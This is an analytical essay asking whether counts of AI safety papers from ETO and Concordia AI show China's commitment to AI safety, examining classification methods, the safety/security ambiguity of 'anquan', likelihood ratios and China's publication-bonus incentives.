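# Whether publication counts reveal a country's commitment to AI safety

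## What do the counts measure, and what would commitment mean?

AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Much of that work is published in papers, which are easy to count, so analysts who want to know how seriously a country takes AI safety often start with its publication count. This is the number of AI safety papers that a database credits to the country in a given period. Some analysts prefer the safety share, which is that number divided by the country's total number of AI papers in the same period. Most of the debate is about China, usually compared with the United States.

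Many of the numbers come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing. Their figures for China seem at first to conflict.

### A low share and a fast climb

Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported ETO's figures in April 2024. American authors published 172,621 AI papers between 2017 and 2021, and 5% of them were about safety, compared with 1% of China's.

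Concordia counts Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, which covers the most capable general-purpose models and dangerous specialised ones, such as models for bioengineering. Its spring report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), found an average of 6 such papers a month over seven months of 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the following six. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) relays Concordia's later figures of around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

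These findings are compatible. The 1% is safety's share of everything Chinese AI researchers published in a period that ended before ChatGPT existed. Concordia's series starts in April 2023 and counts safety papers without comparing them to total output. China may well have had both a tiny share of safety papers and a steeply rising number of them.

China's low safety share is also partly due to the size of its AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the post behind the Semafor story, reported that 40% of the world's safety articles had American authors and 12% had Chinese authors, a ratio of a little over three to one. The gap in safety shares was wider, about five to one, because China publishes so much other AI research, which lowers its share even if its number of safety articles stays the same. In ETO's *The state of global AI research*, the five most prolific institutions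 were all Chinese, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences alone released nearly 20,000 articles between 2017 and 2022.

ETO has updated its data twice since then. The table compares the three releases. "Top-cited" means the most-cited 10% of each year's safety articles.

| Period covered | Safety articles worldwide | US authors | Chinese authors | US authors, top-cited | Chinese authors, top-cited |
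|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (calculated from the US count and share) | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

Some of the apparent collapse in American output is an artefact. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covers 2018–2023, and its figures imply about 13,500 American articles (30% of 45,000). The current page, ETO's *AI safety*, gives only 11,829 for 2019–2024. Yet the same page shows American output growing by 66% over those years, so replacing an early year with a later, bigger one should have raised the total. The underlying records probably changed. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate author-affiliation data and an expanded classification of research fields.

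Growth figures within the latest release are more reliable. From 2019 to 2024, the number of safety articles rose by 365% for China, 119% for the United Kingdom and 66% for the United States. If the American and Chinese growth rates were steady, which is a crude assumption, the totals imply roughly 2,500 American and 2,100 Chinese articles in 2024. The two countries would then be near parity, whereas in ETO's first release the United States led by more than three to one.

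None of this shows what share of China's current AI research is about safety. Calculating that share would require China's total AI output, counted the same way, and that output has also been growing. ETO put safety at about 2% of AI research worldwide in both its 2024 and 2025 analyses, although the number of safety papers had roughly quadrupled over the period each covered. The 1% figure for China is best read as describing only 2017–2021.

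### How a paper enters a count

Each figure depends on three choices: which database to search, what test a paper must pass to count as "safety", and how to assign it to a country.

ETO starts from a database of about 260 million scholarly articles and keeps those with an English title or abstract. This lowers China's count most, because Chinese is the second most common language of academic publishing. ETO's *Documentation* explains that Chinese policies have also made Chinese-language records difficult to obtain. It warns users not to draw definitive conclusions about China's research output from the tool or use it alone to judge which country is "ahead".

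ETO deliberately defines AI safety research broadly, as work that aims to make AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. The definition includes research on robustness (whether a model keeps behaving as intended when its inputs are unusual or hostile), explainability, undesired bias, alignment with human values, and the testing of deployed systems. It excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, and public policy papers are less likely to qualify.

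The final count comes from a program trained to approximate a few analysts' judgement. Staff at the Georgetown center labelled a sample of articles by hand. The team then assembled simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept those whose labels were right at least 74% of the time on a development sample. They used those rules to label a much larger set of articles, trained a classifier on the result, and ran it on every English-language AI article in the database. The 74% is the minimum accuracy for each rule, not the accuracy of the finished classifier. ETO says that the count includes false positives and that the numbers are estimates.

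ETO assigns a paper to countries by the institutions printed on it, not by its authors' nationalities, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford adds to the American count. A paper with one author in Texas and one in Beijing adds a full article to each country's count, and three more authors in Beijing would not change either count. This rule matters because international collaboration is common. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), a news report on a quarterly index of AI research, puts international collaborations at 29.9% of AI papers. Many of the safety papers counted for China may therefore also be counted for the United States.

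Concordia made different choices at every step. For its 2024 dataset, it collected preprints and papers with a "substantial contribution" from Chinese authors, a stricter but vaguer condition than one affiliation. It included only studies of frontier models, chiefly large models and AI for scientific research. It left out military weapons, data security and the protection of model weights, and it acknowledged that its rule excluded many safety-relevant papers on smaller models. Nationality is hard to define here as well. The report's list of key research groups included Microsoft Research Asia, which is part of an American company, and a ByteDance team whose safety researchers worked in the United States.

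Suppose two countries each publish 10,000 AI papers in a year. Country A has 500 papers on biased hiring software, explainable medical imaging and noise-resistant image classifiers, plus 20 on keeping frontier models under control. Country B has 100 papers on those everyday problems and 60 on controlling frontier models. Both counts are accurate, but A leads by 520 to 160 and looks more responsible under ETO's broad definition of AI safety, while B leads by 60 to 20 if only the frontier papers count.

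The real definitions are about that far apart. Concordia's averages come to about 130 Chinese papers in thirteen months of 2023 and 2024, while ETO counts 6,772 over six years, or more than 1,100 a year. Trends also depend on the definition. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that safety's share of papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, based on a language model's reading of every title and abstract. ETO's share, which covers the whole literature and uses its own test, had barely moved from 2% by 2023. The periods differ, but a reader who saw only one of these results would get a very different idea of the field than one who saw only the other.

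### Whether Concordia's series is one series

Concordia AI released the 2026 edition of its report, with a companion website, on 14 July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The four figures usually quoted from its work come from several editions and are not entirely consistent.

The figures of 6 and 15 are averages over several months, while EconoTimes presents 36 and 57 as single-month totals, which can be unusually high or low. This is probably a minor concern for the latest figure, because The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes Concordia's database as showing 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026. However, the same podcast's notes put the 2023 level at "a couple of papers a month", while Concordia's own report gives an average of 6 from that spring. Because the starting figure is so small and uncertain, the growth multiple is imprecise, and both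 "about ninefold" and "more than tenfold" are defensible.

The inclusion rules are a bigger problem. EconoTimes gives the counts without them, so it is unclear whether a paper that qualified in 2026 would have qualified in 2023. Even an unchanged rule would cover different work over time. In 2024 Concordia classed GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as frontier models, but not GPT-3. Since then, models at least as capable as those two have become standard in research, and ETO found that the number of articles on large language models of every kind grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024. If "frontier" keeps meaning "a large model", the count will include more and more papers that would once have used a small model and been left out. The rise is surely real in part, but the counts alone can't show how much of it reflects a shift towards safety.

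Both organisations have a stake in the subject. Concordia's head, Brian Tse, wrote a *Time* op-ed arguing that China takes AI safety seriously (listed with an interview with him in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*). ETO's parent center has received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, is a prominent advocate of AI safety. That is a reason to check their data. Concordia's is easier to check because its database lists the papers, so a sceptic can dispute them individually. Licensing restrictions keep ETO's underlying records private.

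### Anquan

The Chinese term for AI safety is 人工智能安全, and its last two characters, anquan, mean both "safety" and "security". English-speaking researchers usually distinguish safety, which is protection against harm that an AI system might cause, from security, which is protection of the system against attack. The Chinese term covers accident prevention, cybersecurity and political security. Concordia writes "AI safety/security" where the meaning is unclear, and ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, does the same with the title of a 2025 report by the state think tank CAICT.

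The political sense of anquan matters in practice. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research which found that political requirements have increasingly entered China's technical standards for generative AI, within the same frameworks that deal with safety and security. A company can therefore spend heavily on anquan while most of the money goes to stopping a chatbot from discussing forbidden subjects. In 2024, Concordia found a milder version of this in several influential industry associations, which had set up committees on AI safety and security that focused mainly on content and data security, with little on frontier risks.

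A single paper can fall into both categories. FLAMES, a benchmark from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests models for standard kinds of harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. SALAD-Bench, another of the laboratory's benchmarks, covers biological and chemical harms, malware and attacks on infrastructure, which Western safety researchers would recognise as safety topics. Both benchmarks count as anquan, so searching Chinese documents for the word will collect far too much, but discounting everything under that label as censorship will exclude work on biological weapons.

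Careful translation helps with single words. American and Chinese participants in one dialogue published a joint glossary of AI terms in national security in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes that the glossary gives parallel definitions and is not meant to harmonise policy. An analyst still has to read the paper or budget line to see which sense of a term is meant.

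### Commitment as readiness to pay

From here on, commitment to AI safety means willingness to give up money, staff time, speed or capability for it, and to keep doing so under competition. Other things can produce papers just as well and are easily mistaken for commitment.

Publication counts can reflect researchers' interests. A researcher who finds jailbreaks fascinating will write about them whether or not any official would delay a model's release. Counts can also reflect research capacity, since a country with as many AI researchers as China will publish a good deal on almost every AI topic.

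A government's statements are another possible sign of commitment. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that after the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, China increasingly treated AI as an engine of economic growth, but also began to speak more concretely about catastrophic risks and to present a new network of institutions as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. These statements may have been sincere, but they did not require China to give up any growth. The United States has likewise combined talk of risk with the pursuit of growth. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither government agreed to slow anything down.

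A sacrifice is good evidence of a motive when rival motives would not have led anyone to make it. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) applies this reasoning to climate policy, arguing that Chinese leaders truly believe in climate change and do not support clean technology only to reduce oil and gas imports. China has plenty of coal, so a government worried about energy security alone would have no reason to make such an effort to move away from it. The form of this argument is right, though the example is open to dispute because dirty air is also a reason to burn less coal.

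Money an AI company spends on filtering political content is weak evidence of concern about accidents, because the company has to spend it anyway. Work that makes a model more reliable for paying customers is also weak evidence. Holding back a profitable model because it gives too much help with pathogens would be strong evidence, especially if a competitor were about to release its own.

Commitment matters here because other governments want to predict what a country will do when safety and speed conflict. Good behaviour that requires no sacrifice is a poor guide to that. The definition may still seem unfair to a country where safety requires little sacrifice, since that country could do everything necessary, and keep its citizens just as safe, without ever having to make one.

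### Whose commitment?

People and organisations, not countries, write papers and delay models, and those within a country can disagree. In the month of the Washington summit, Anthropic's chief executive was proposing a coordinated slowdown while President Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI, so there was no single answer to whether "America" was willing to slow down. For China, the commitments of at least four actors need to be considered separately.

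China's central government can bind everyone else in the country, and its signals on AI safety are mixed. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at Britain's 2023 summit, and Concordia's newsletter reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk. An earlier issue, *AI Safety in China #24*, summarised a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Paper counts track central government commitment poorly even where a government's signals are clearer. Britain convened the 2023 summit and set up one of the first state AI safety institutes, yet ETO credits it with 2,471 safety articles for 2019–2024, slightly fewer than Germany's 2,588.

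Local governments in China write their own AI policies. By spring 2024, the three biggest AI hubs had issued policies on large models or artificial general intelligence. Concordia judged that these policies aimed mainly to speed up development, though they included provisions on ethics and testing. A city that competes for AI companies has its own reasons to regulate them lightly, regardless of the central government's views.

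Companies decide whether to release a particular model. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, roughly estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. They also report from conversations with employees that slowing the development cycle is widely seen as too costly. They were seeking donations and partners for their own auditing project, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. If the estimate is about right, a Chinese company can appear on several safety papers a year without giving up much.

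Among those who might be committed to AI safety, researchers have the most direct connection to the papers. Most of the groups that Concordia identified in 2024 were in universities, where a professor can choose a safety topic without permission from a ministry or a product manager. That choice may well express real concern. The professor gives up another paper they could have written, while the state and the companies give up almost nothing.

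## How strong is the step from a paper count to a national priority?

Analysts often treat safety papers as a sign of what a country cares about. In August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment cited a growing number of research papers, along with public statements and government documents, as evidence that China shared Western scientists' concern about catastrophic AI risks. Semafor relied on papers alone when it suggested that safety's small share of AI research raised questions about public and private priorities. But if professors can choose safety topics without a ministry's permission, a rise in safety papers may not be the result of government policy.

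### From a priority to a paper

When a government makes AI safety a priority, money and posts follow, people do the research and publish it, and a database counts the papers. An analyst who infers the priority from the count alone can be wrong if any of these steps happens for another reason or doesn't happen.

Safety research can get money and posts even when the government hasn't made safety a priority. A university with a growing AI department will hire some people who happen to work on safety, and a company may pay for tests because its customers want reliable products. In China the money may come from a budget for anquan that officials meant mainly for content control. A sincere priority can also go unfunded, for instance if ministers announce it but leave the funding to cities that are competing for AI companies.

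Research doesn't need earmarked money either. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a survey of three machine-learning conferences, also searched safety papers for ties to known safety organisations and funders. It found such ties in 5 of 9 papers from 2019 but only 150 of 954 from 2026, so most of the growth came from researchers outside the dedicated safety institutions. The search used a hand-picked list of organisations and would probably have missed a grant from a Chinese ministry, but the field has clearly grown a lot without funders dedicated to safety. A government can also fund safety posts and get little safety research, because few people are trained to fill them or because the people hired carry on with their old work under a new name.

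Rewards for publishing can raise the number of papers without any extra research, and secrecy can hide research completely. ETO warns that militaries and companies may never write up some of their work, and says it cannot tell how much.

A change in a database's coverage can alter a country's count even when its research output stays the same. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) described its series as covering papers in English and Chinese. The version that replaced it in April 2026, *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), covers only papers with an English title or abstract. Both use data from the same Georgetown center, so a reader comparing them could mistake the loss of Chinese-language records for a decline in Chinese research.

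Search rules affect the count even more. Lu, Tang and Zhou (2023), in *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification*, searched Web of Science, a large index of journals, for AI papers from 2013 to 2022. The phrase "artificial intelligence" alone returned 95,835 papers, while a longer list of terms from earlier researchers returned 662,844, even though that search covered a smaller part of the index. Missing data on authors' institutions adds to the uncertainty. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, used OpenAlex, an open index that records institutions for only about 51% of AI papers, so his country shares describe only those papers.

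Classification errors can also favour countries that publish many AI papers. Suppose, for illustration, that ETO's classifier mislabels one in every 200 ordinary AI papers as a safety paper. ETO credits China with 459,932 AI papers for 2019–2024 and the United States with 261,681. About 2,300 of China's safety papers would then be mislabelled, a third of its safety count, compared with about 1,250 for the United States, roughly a tenth.

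### How far should a rise in papers move an opinion?

A likelihood ratio puts a number on the strength of evidence. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is worthless as evidence, because it was equally likely either way. The ratio also fixes how far an opinion should move:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

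In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 40 are committed to AI safety, so a country picked at random has a 40% chance of being committed. The number of safety papers is rising in 80% of the committed countries and 60% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 1.33. That makes 32 committed countries with rising counts and 36 uncommitted ones. If the chosen country's count is rising, the chance that it is committed goes up from 40% to 32 in 68, or 47%.

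Suppose instead that the analyst learns the country has done something costly, such as holding back a profitable model because of its risks. If half the committed countries would do that and only 10% of the others would, the likelihood ratio is 5. Out of 100 countries, 40 of them committed, 20 committed countries and 6 uncommitted ones would do it, so the chance that this country is committed rises from 40% to 77%.

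On the same figures, a lack of growth would be stronger evidence than growth. The paper count does not rise in 8 of the committed countries and 24 of the others, so a lack of growth lowers the chance that a country is committed from 40% to 25%. Treating a low or stagnant count as a bad sign is therefore somewhat better justified than treating a rising one as a good sign, provided that the count would have included the work if it existed.

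The ratio for papers is so low because a national priority leads to papers through funding, and papers often rise without new funding. Suppose that 90% of committed countries put new money into safety research, as do 30% of the others for other reasons, and that papers rise in 83% of countries with new money and 50% of those without it. These assumptions produce the 80% and 60% in the example. An analyst who could see the new money directly would have a ratio of 3 and would move from 40% to 67%, while one who saw only the rise in papers would move from 40% to 47%.

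The 60% is the most debatable figure, and it may be too low. ETO's data show that safety papers rose between 2019 and 2024 in all ten of the countries that publish the most of them, with increases ranging from 66% in the United States to 1,481% in India. If some rise is almost certain everywhere, say 99% likely with commitment and 95% likely without it, then learning of a rise lifts the analyst's estimate that a country is committed only from 40% to 41%. Stronger evidence would have to come from the size of the rise or the subject of the papers.

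Combining several counts doesn't help much, because they aren't independent. ETO's count, Concordia's and the conference survey's have all risen, but the same paper can appear in all three, and the boom in large language models has pushed all of them up. If the three rises were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, they would lift the chance of commitment from 40% to 61%.

### Totals, shares and trends

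The 1% figure covers 2017–2021, but we can use ETO's total for Chinese AI papers to calculate a more recent safety share for China. The counts and growth rates in the table are ETO's for 2019–2024, and dividing these figures gives the shares and the last column.

| Country | AI papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Growth in AI papers | Growth in safety papers | Safety share in 2024 as a multiple of 2019 |
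|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5% | 35% | 66% | 1.2 |
| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5% | 119% | 365% | 2.1 |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 2,471 | 3.2% | 48% | 119% | 1.5 |
| Germany | 66,723 | 2,588 | 3.9% | 43% | 139% | 1.7 |
| India | 186,797 | 2,327 | 1.2% | 212% | 1,481% | 5.1 |
| Japan | 57,389 | 931 | 1.6% | 14% | 130% | 2.0 |

A country's total number of safety papers is the weakest evidence of its priorities, because it mostly reflects the size of the country's research system. Nine of the ten countries that publish the most AI papers are also among the ten that publish the most safety papers. The total is still the right figure for measuring how much safety research a country contributes, since a useful result is just as useful however much else the country publishes.

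A share corrects for size but depends on everything else the country publishes, which can produce odd results. In the older figures, 5% of 172,621 American AI papers is about 8,600 safety papers. With a 1% safety share, China would have needed about 863,000 AI papers to match that, five times the American total. ETO found only about 1.2 million AI papers worldwide for 2017–2022, a period one year longer. On the newer figures, China would need about three times as many AI papers as the US to match its number of safety papers, and it has 1.8 times as many.

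The threefold difference in safety shares has two causes of almost equal size. American institutions published 1.75 times as many safety papers as Chinese ones, and Chinese institutions published 1.76 times as many AI papers overall as American ones. If China had published the same number of safety papers as it did, but only as many AI papers overall as the United States, its safety share would have been 2.6% instead of 1.5%.

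Poleg, in *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, finds that Chinese institutions now appear on roughly twice the share of AI papers that American ones do. Much of China's extra output is applied work. Among the twelve largest AI topics, Poleg finds China ahead in most of the big applied ones. State Grid, China's main electricity company, published 1,834 AI papers in the period, more than Meta or the search company Baidu. If its engineers published another thousand on finding faults in power lines, China's safety share would fall with no change in its safety research.

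Medicine is an exception, because medical AI lowers the American safety share more than the Chinese one. ETO credits American authors with 21% of nearly 200,000 papers on AI in medicine and Chinese authors with 15%. Those papers make up about 16% of all American AI papers and under 7% of Chinese ones. Computer vision and robotics are more likely explanations for China's low share, because ETO found that Chinese researchers concentrate on both more than Americans do.

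If a country puts enormous effort into AI and very little of it into safety, that suggests, on the face of it, what the country values. The inference would be convincing if somebody were dividing up the effort, but it is doubtful that anyone in Beijing has ever weighed a State Grid engineer's paper against a paper on controlling advanced models. A better denominator would be the country's papers on large models, which are the systems that frontier safety researchers worry about. Japan's safety share is also almost identical to China's, at 1.6% after doubling since 2019, so anyone who reads indifference into the Chinese figure should read it into the Japanese one too.

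Trends avoid some of these problems by comparing a country with its own past. A large applied sector or a habit of publishing in Chinese will distort the 2019 and 2024 figures in much the same way. If growth was steady over the period, China's safety share rose from about 0.9% to 1.9% and America's from about 4% to 5%. That would make the American share more than four times the Chinese one in 2019 and about two and a half times in 2024. This trend is better evidence of a change in China than either the total or the average share.

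Trends in paper counts also reflect changes in science worldwide, which weakens them as evidence of a national priority. In *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2020) analysed 60 years of abstracts and found that AI output in both countries grew very steadily over decades. Research topics in both countries also changed sharply around 1990, when interest in neural networks surged. Because output grew so steadily through decades of changing policy, it is not a sensitive measure of policy. Researchers in rival countries also evidently take up the same subjects at the same time without their governments sharing a priority.

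### Does the rise from 36 to 57 papers beat ordinary growth?

Concordia's count of Chinese frontier safety papers rose 58% in ten months, from around 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026. AI papers of all kinds were increasing too. If their number doubles every two years, 36 papers would become about 48 after ten months with no shift towards safety, which is 9 fewer than Concordia counted. Monthly counts of about 50 typically vary by about 7 through chance alone, and the June figure is also subject to chance.

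The assumed doubling time of two years is a round number, and measured growth rates for AI research vary widely. MoClaw, a software vendor, reported on its blog that submissions to the main AI categories of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before review, grew by 30.7% a year between 2018 and 2025. It gives a doubling time of 2.3 years, but at that rate doubling takes 2.6. It also reported that submissions to the single category named "artificial intelligence" grew by 77.9% in the latest year. The table shows how many papers to expect in April 2026 at each rate. The last column gives the approximate probability of a jump at least as steep as the real one, if safety papers had grown at exactly that rate and appeared independently of one another.

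| Assumed growth | Yearly rate | Papers expected in April 2026 | Chance of a jump this steep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 36 | 2% |
| Chinese AI papers, 2019–2024 (ETO) | 17% | 41 | 7% |
| arXiv's main AI categories, 2018–2025 (MoClaw) | 31% | 45 | 16% |
| Doubling every two years | 41% | 48 | 24% |
| Papers on large language models, 2019–2024 (ETO) | 58% | 53 | 40% |
| arXiv's "artificial intelligence" category, latest year (MoClaw) | 78% | 58 | 58% |

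The number of Chinese safety papers almost certainly increased, since a jump from 36 to 57 would be unlikely if nothing had changed. It is much less clear whether it grew faster than AI research. The growth rate for papers on large language models is probably the fairest comparison, because Concordia counts mainly papers about large models, and growth at that rate would account for all but 4 of the 57 papers.

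The calculation also assumes that Concordia applied the same rules in both months and that June and April are comparable, which they may not be. Systems Mechanobiology, a project that tracks arXiv submissions, notes that papers often cluster around conference deadlines, which makes single months more erratic than the table allows. Subjects unrelated to AI safety have seen similar jumps. The blog post *Looks Like it is Happening…* found that arXiv submissions in theoretical high-energy physics rose 73%, from 659 in January 2025 to 1,137 in January 2026, an increase no one would attribute to a new national priority.

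Concordia's longer series is much stronger evidence. It averaged 6 papers a month in the middle of 2023, nearly three years before the count of 57. At the growth rate for large-language-model papers, that average would have reached about 21 a month by April 2026, and even at 78% a year it would have reached only about 29. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, so general growth in AI publishing doesn't account for the whole rise.

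That still doesn't show that the rise reflects a Chinese priority. Part of it may come from the spread of large models into ordinary safety research, and part must come from the worldwide turn towards safety that also appears at the leading conferences. Isolating a Chinese effect would require monthly counts for other countries under Concordia's rules. The closest available estimate is a guess by the host of The Cognitive Revolution that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month, a range far too wide to show a trend.

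### Do paper counts measure commitment at all?

In test and survey design, construct validity means that a measure captures what it is named for. A bathroom scale is a valid measure of weight but a poor measure of health, even though the two are related. Similarly, ETO's count can be a sound estimate of published safety research but a poor measure of a country's commitment to safety.

A valid measure of commitment should agree with other signs of commitment and not depend heavily on anything unrelated. The safety count depends heavily on the size of a country's AI research and, as the British figures showed, can disagree with a government's other signals. Using safety's share of each country's AI research instead removes the effect of size but puts Britain further behind Germany, at 3.2% compared with 3.9%.

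Paper counts are also slow to reflect a change in commitment, because researchers first have to win a grant, hire people, run experiments and publish the results. Averaging over several years adds to the delay. China's 1.5%, for example, gives papers from 2019 the same weight as papers from 2024.

ETO's documentation describes published research as one facet of a country's activity in a technology. It lists building organisations that can use the technology well and govern it as another, so readers who infer the quality of a country's AI governance from its papers are using the data for something its compilers put outside its scope. Hung likewise treats citations as a sign of influence but not of quality, and says that publication data alone cannot establish whether China can shape the direction of AI.

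Every measure of commitment is imperfect, and paper counts have practical advantages. Papers are public and dated, they exist for every country, and sceptics can read them. Budgets are often secret, and acts that require a sacrifice are too rare to compare year by year. These are good reasons to keep counting papers and to look more closely when a count changes sharply, but they don't make the counts stronger evidence of commitment.

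A paper count is much better evidence of a country's ability to do safety research than of its motive for doing it. Tsinghua University published 588 safety papers between 2019 and 2024, second only to Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, with 646. Tsinghua had the most papers among the most-cited tenth, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126, although Carnegie Mellon's averaged more than twice as many citations each.

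Concordia's list of key research groups shows similar strength. In 2024 *The State of AI Safety in China* listed 11 groups. Each had at least one researcher who was among the last two or three names, where senior authors usually appear, on three or more frontier safety papers. Eight had a leading safety researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who ranked in the top 2% of their field by citations. EconoTimes reported that by July 2026 the list had grown to 28 groups, 20 of them at universities. Concordia may have changed its threshold in between, as it did before the 2024 edition, but writing papers like these takes people who understand the subject. If the Chinese government decided to spend heavily on AI safety, it would already have experienced researchers to hire.

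## Do publication incentives inflate the count?

For about thirty years, many Chinese universities paid researchers a bonus for each paper. The number of Chinese safety papers may therefore be growing only because academics there are writing more papers on every subject to earn money and promotion.

### What Chinese universities rewarded

Nanjing University's physics department started the practice around 1990, when it offered $25 for each paper in a journal indexed by Web of Science. Nanjing led Chinese universities in such papers for seven years in a row, and others copied its policy. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) analysed 168 reward policies that 100 universities adopted between 1999 and 2016. Payments for a single paper ranged from $30 to $165,000. The largest were for papers in *Nature* and *Science*, for which the average reward rose from $26,212 in 2008 to $43,783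 in 2016. The reward for a paper in *PLOS One*, a lower-ranked journal, was about $1,000, still more than a month's salary for an average professor.

Most policies based the payment on the journal's rank or average citations. Another 31 offered a flat rate for any indexed paper, and 15 factored in the paper's own citations. None of these formulas depended on the paper's topic.

The sample wasn't random, because many universities keep their policies internal and the researchers used the ones they could find. It covers 25 of China's 39 top-tier universities but only 42 of its 1,124 ordinary ones, and those 42 published about twice as many international papers as the ordinary average. This weak coverage of ordinary universities matters because they paid the most per paper, with $1,661 for a paper in *PLOS One* in 2016, compared with $401 in the top tier. Quan and colleagues credit the bonuses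 with a radical increase in Chinese publishing, but they didn't test whether universities that paid more also published more.

Smaller bonuses seem to have been common. In a survey reported in *China's science, technology, engineering, and mathematics (STEM) research environment*, 550 of 731 researchers said their department or university rewarded papers in foreign English-language journals, usually with 500 to 5,000 yuan.

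Career rules probably mattered at least as much as cash. In *China's Research Evaluation Reform*, Shu, Liu and Larivière (2022) describe how papers in the Science Citation Index, the natural-science part of Web of Science, became mandatory for doctoral degrees, hiring, promotion and grant applications. Universities also judged papers by lists of approved venues. The most common reward formula used a ranking from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which puts only the top 5% of journals in each discipline in its first class. Some universities made their own blacklists and whitelists, according to a 2020 paper from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science.

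Rewards per paper favour research that is quick to finish. One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers on new crystal structures in a single journal and collected more than half of the university's cash rewards between 2004 and 2009. *China's SCI-indexed publications* (Liu, 2020) reports that by 2018 China had become the largest source of papers in the Science Citation Index.

### What changed after 2020

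In February 2020, China's science and education ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for papers. The order also forbade hiring or promoting researchers solely on their number of papers or citations, according to Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020). The immediate cause was public anger at scientists who had published early findings about the new coronavirus in international journals, where many Chinese doctors couldn't easily read them. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), a Chinese account of the reform, says it aimed to return to judging research by its content and practical contribution.

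Compliance was uneven at first. Shu and colleagues found that 16 of China's 31 provincial-level governments issued their own documents, none of which offered an alternative to counting papers. The other 15 just forwarded the ministries' text. Some universities replaced cash with points that staff could convert into salary at the end of the year. The education ministry also kept promoting the Double First-Class programme, which uses Web of Science indicators to select universities for extra funding.

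Later reports suggest that the pressure has eased in some places and persisted in others. Semafor's *Chinese scientists admit to faking research over institutional pressure* described a 2024 study in which a faculty head reportedly told academics who missed publication targets to "leave as soon as possible". Other Chinese scientists objected that the study's author had spoken to only a few people. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, a review of research on brain haemorrhage, suggested that Double First-Class pressure may explain why misconduct continued after the ban on bonuses. However, China Daily (2026) reports that some universities have relaxed their publication requirements.

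China's output didn't fall. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports about 604,000 papers in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025 in Scopus, another large index. That is a rise of 117%, although the text gives 54%. Growth in research spending and staff could have raised output even if the reform had worked. None of these sources compares universities that dropped their bonuses with similar ones that kept them, so the reform's effect on the number of papers is unknown.

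One newer rule could lower China's count. The National Natural Science Foundation of China requires at least 20% of the representative papers from projects funded since 2025 to appear in domestic journals. Because ETO has trouble obtaining Chinese-language records, it may miss some of the papers that move to domestic journals under this rule.

### Rewards for any paper and rewards for safety papers

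Paying researchers a bonus for any paper makes publication totals hard to compare between countries. The bonus can by itself explain a rising share of safety papers only if it increases their number by a larger percentage than that of other papers. The table illustrates this for an invented country with 100,000 AI papers, 1,500 of them about safety.

| What happens | AI papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
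|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards | 100,000 | 1,500 | 1.5% |
| A bonus for any paper raises output by 40% in every subject | 140,000 | 2,100 | 1.5% |
| The same bonus produces 40,000 papers, none on safety | 140,000 | 1,500 | 1.1% |
| Safety becomes fashionable and 1,000 papers switch to it | 100,000 | 2,500 | 2.5% |

ETO's figures give a rough upper limit on the effect of general publication incentives in China. If bonuses and promotion rules caused all the growth in Chinese AI papers between 2019 and 2024, and safety papers grew at the same rate, China would have published about 1,000 safety papers in 2024. General incentives can therefore explain at most that many of the roughly 2,100 safety papers estimated earlier, and something specific to safety must explain the rest.

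The timing is also evidence against bonuses as the cause of the rise in the safety share. Universities had paid them for decades before the share rose, and the ministries banned them just as the rise was starting. The incentive may have survived in another form, but there is no sign that it became much stronger.

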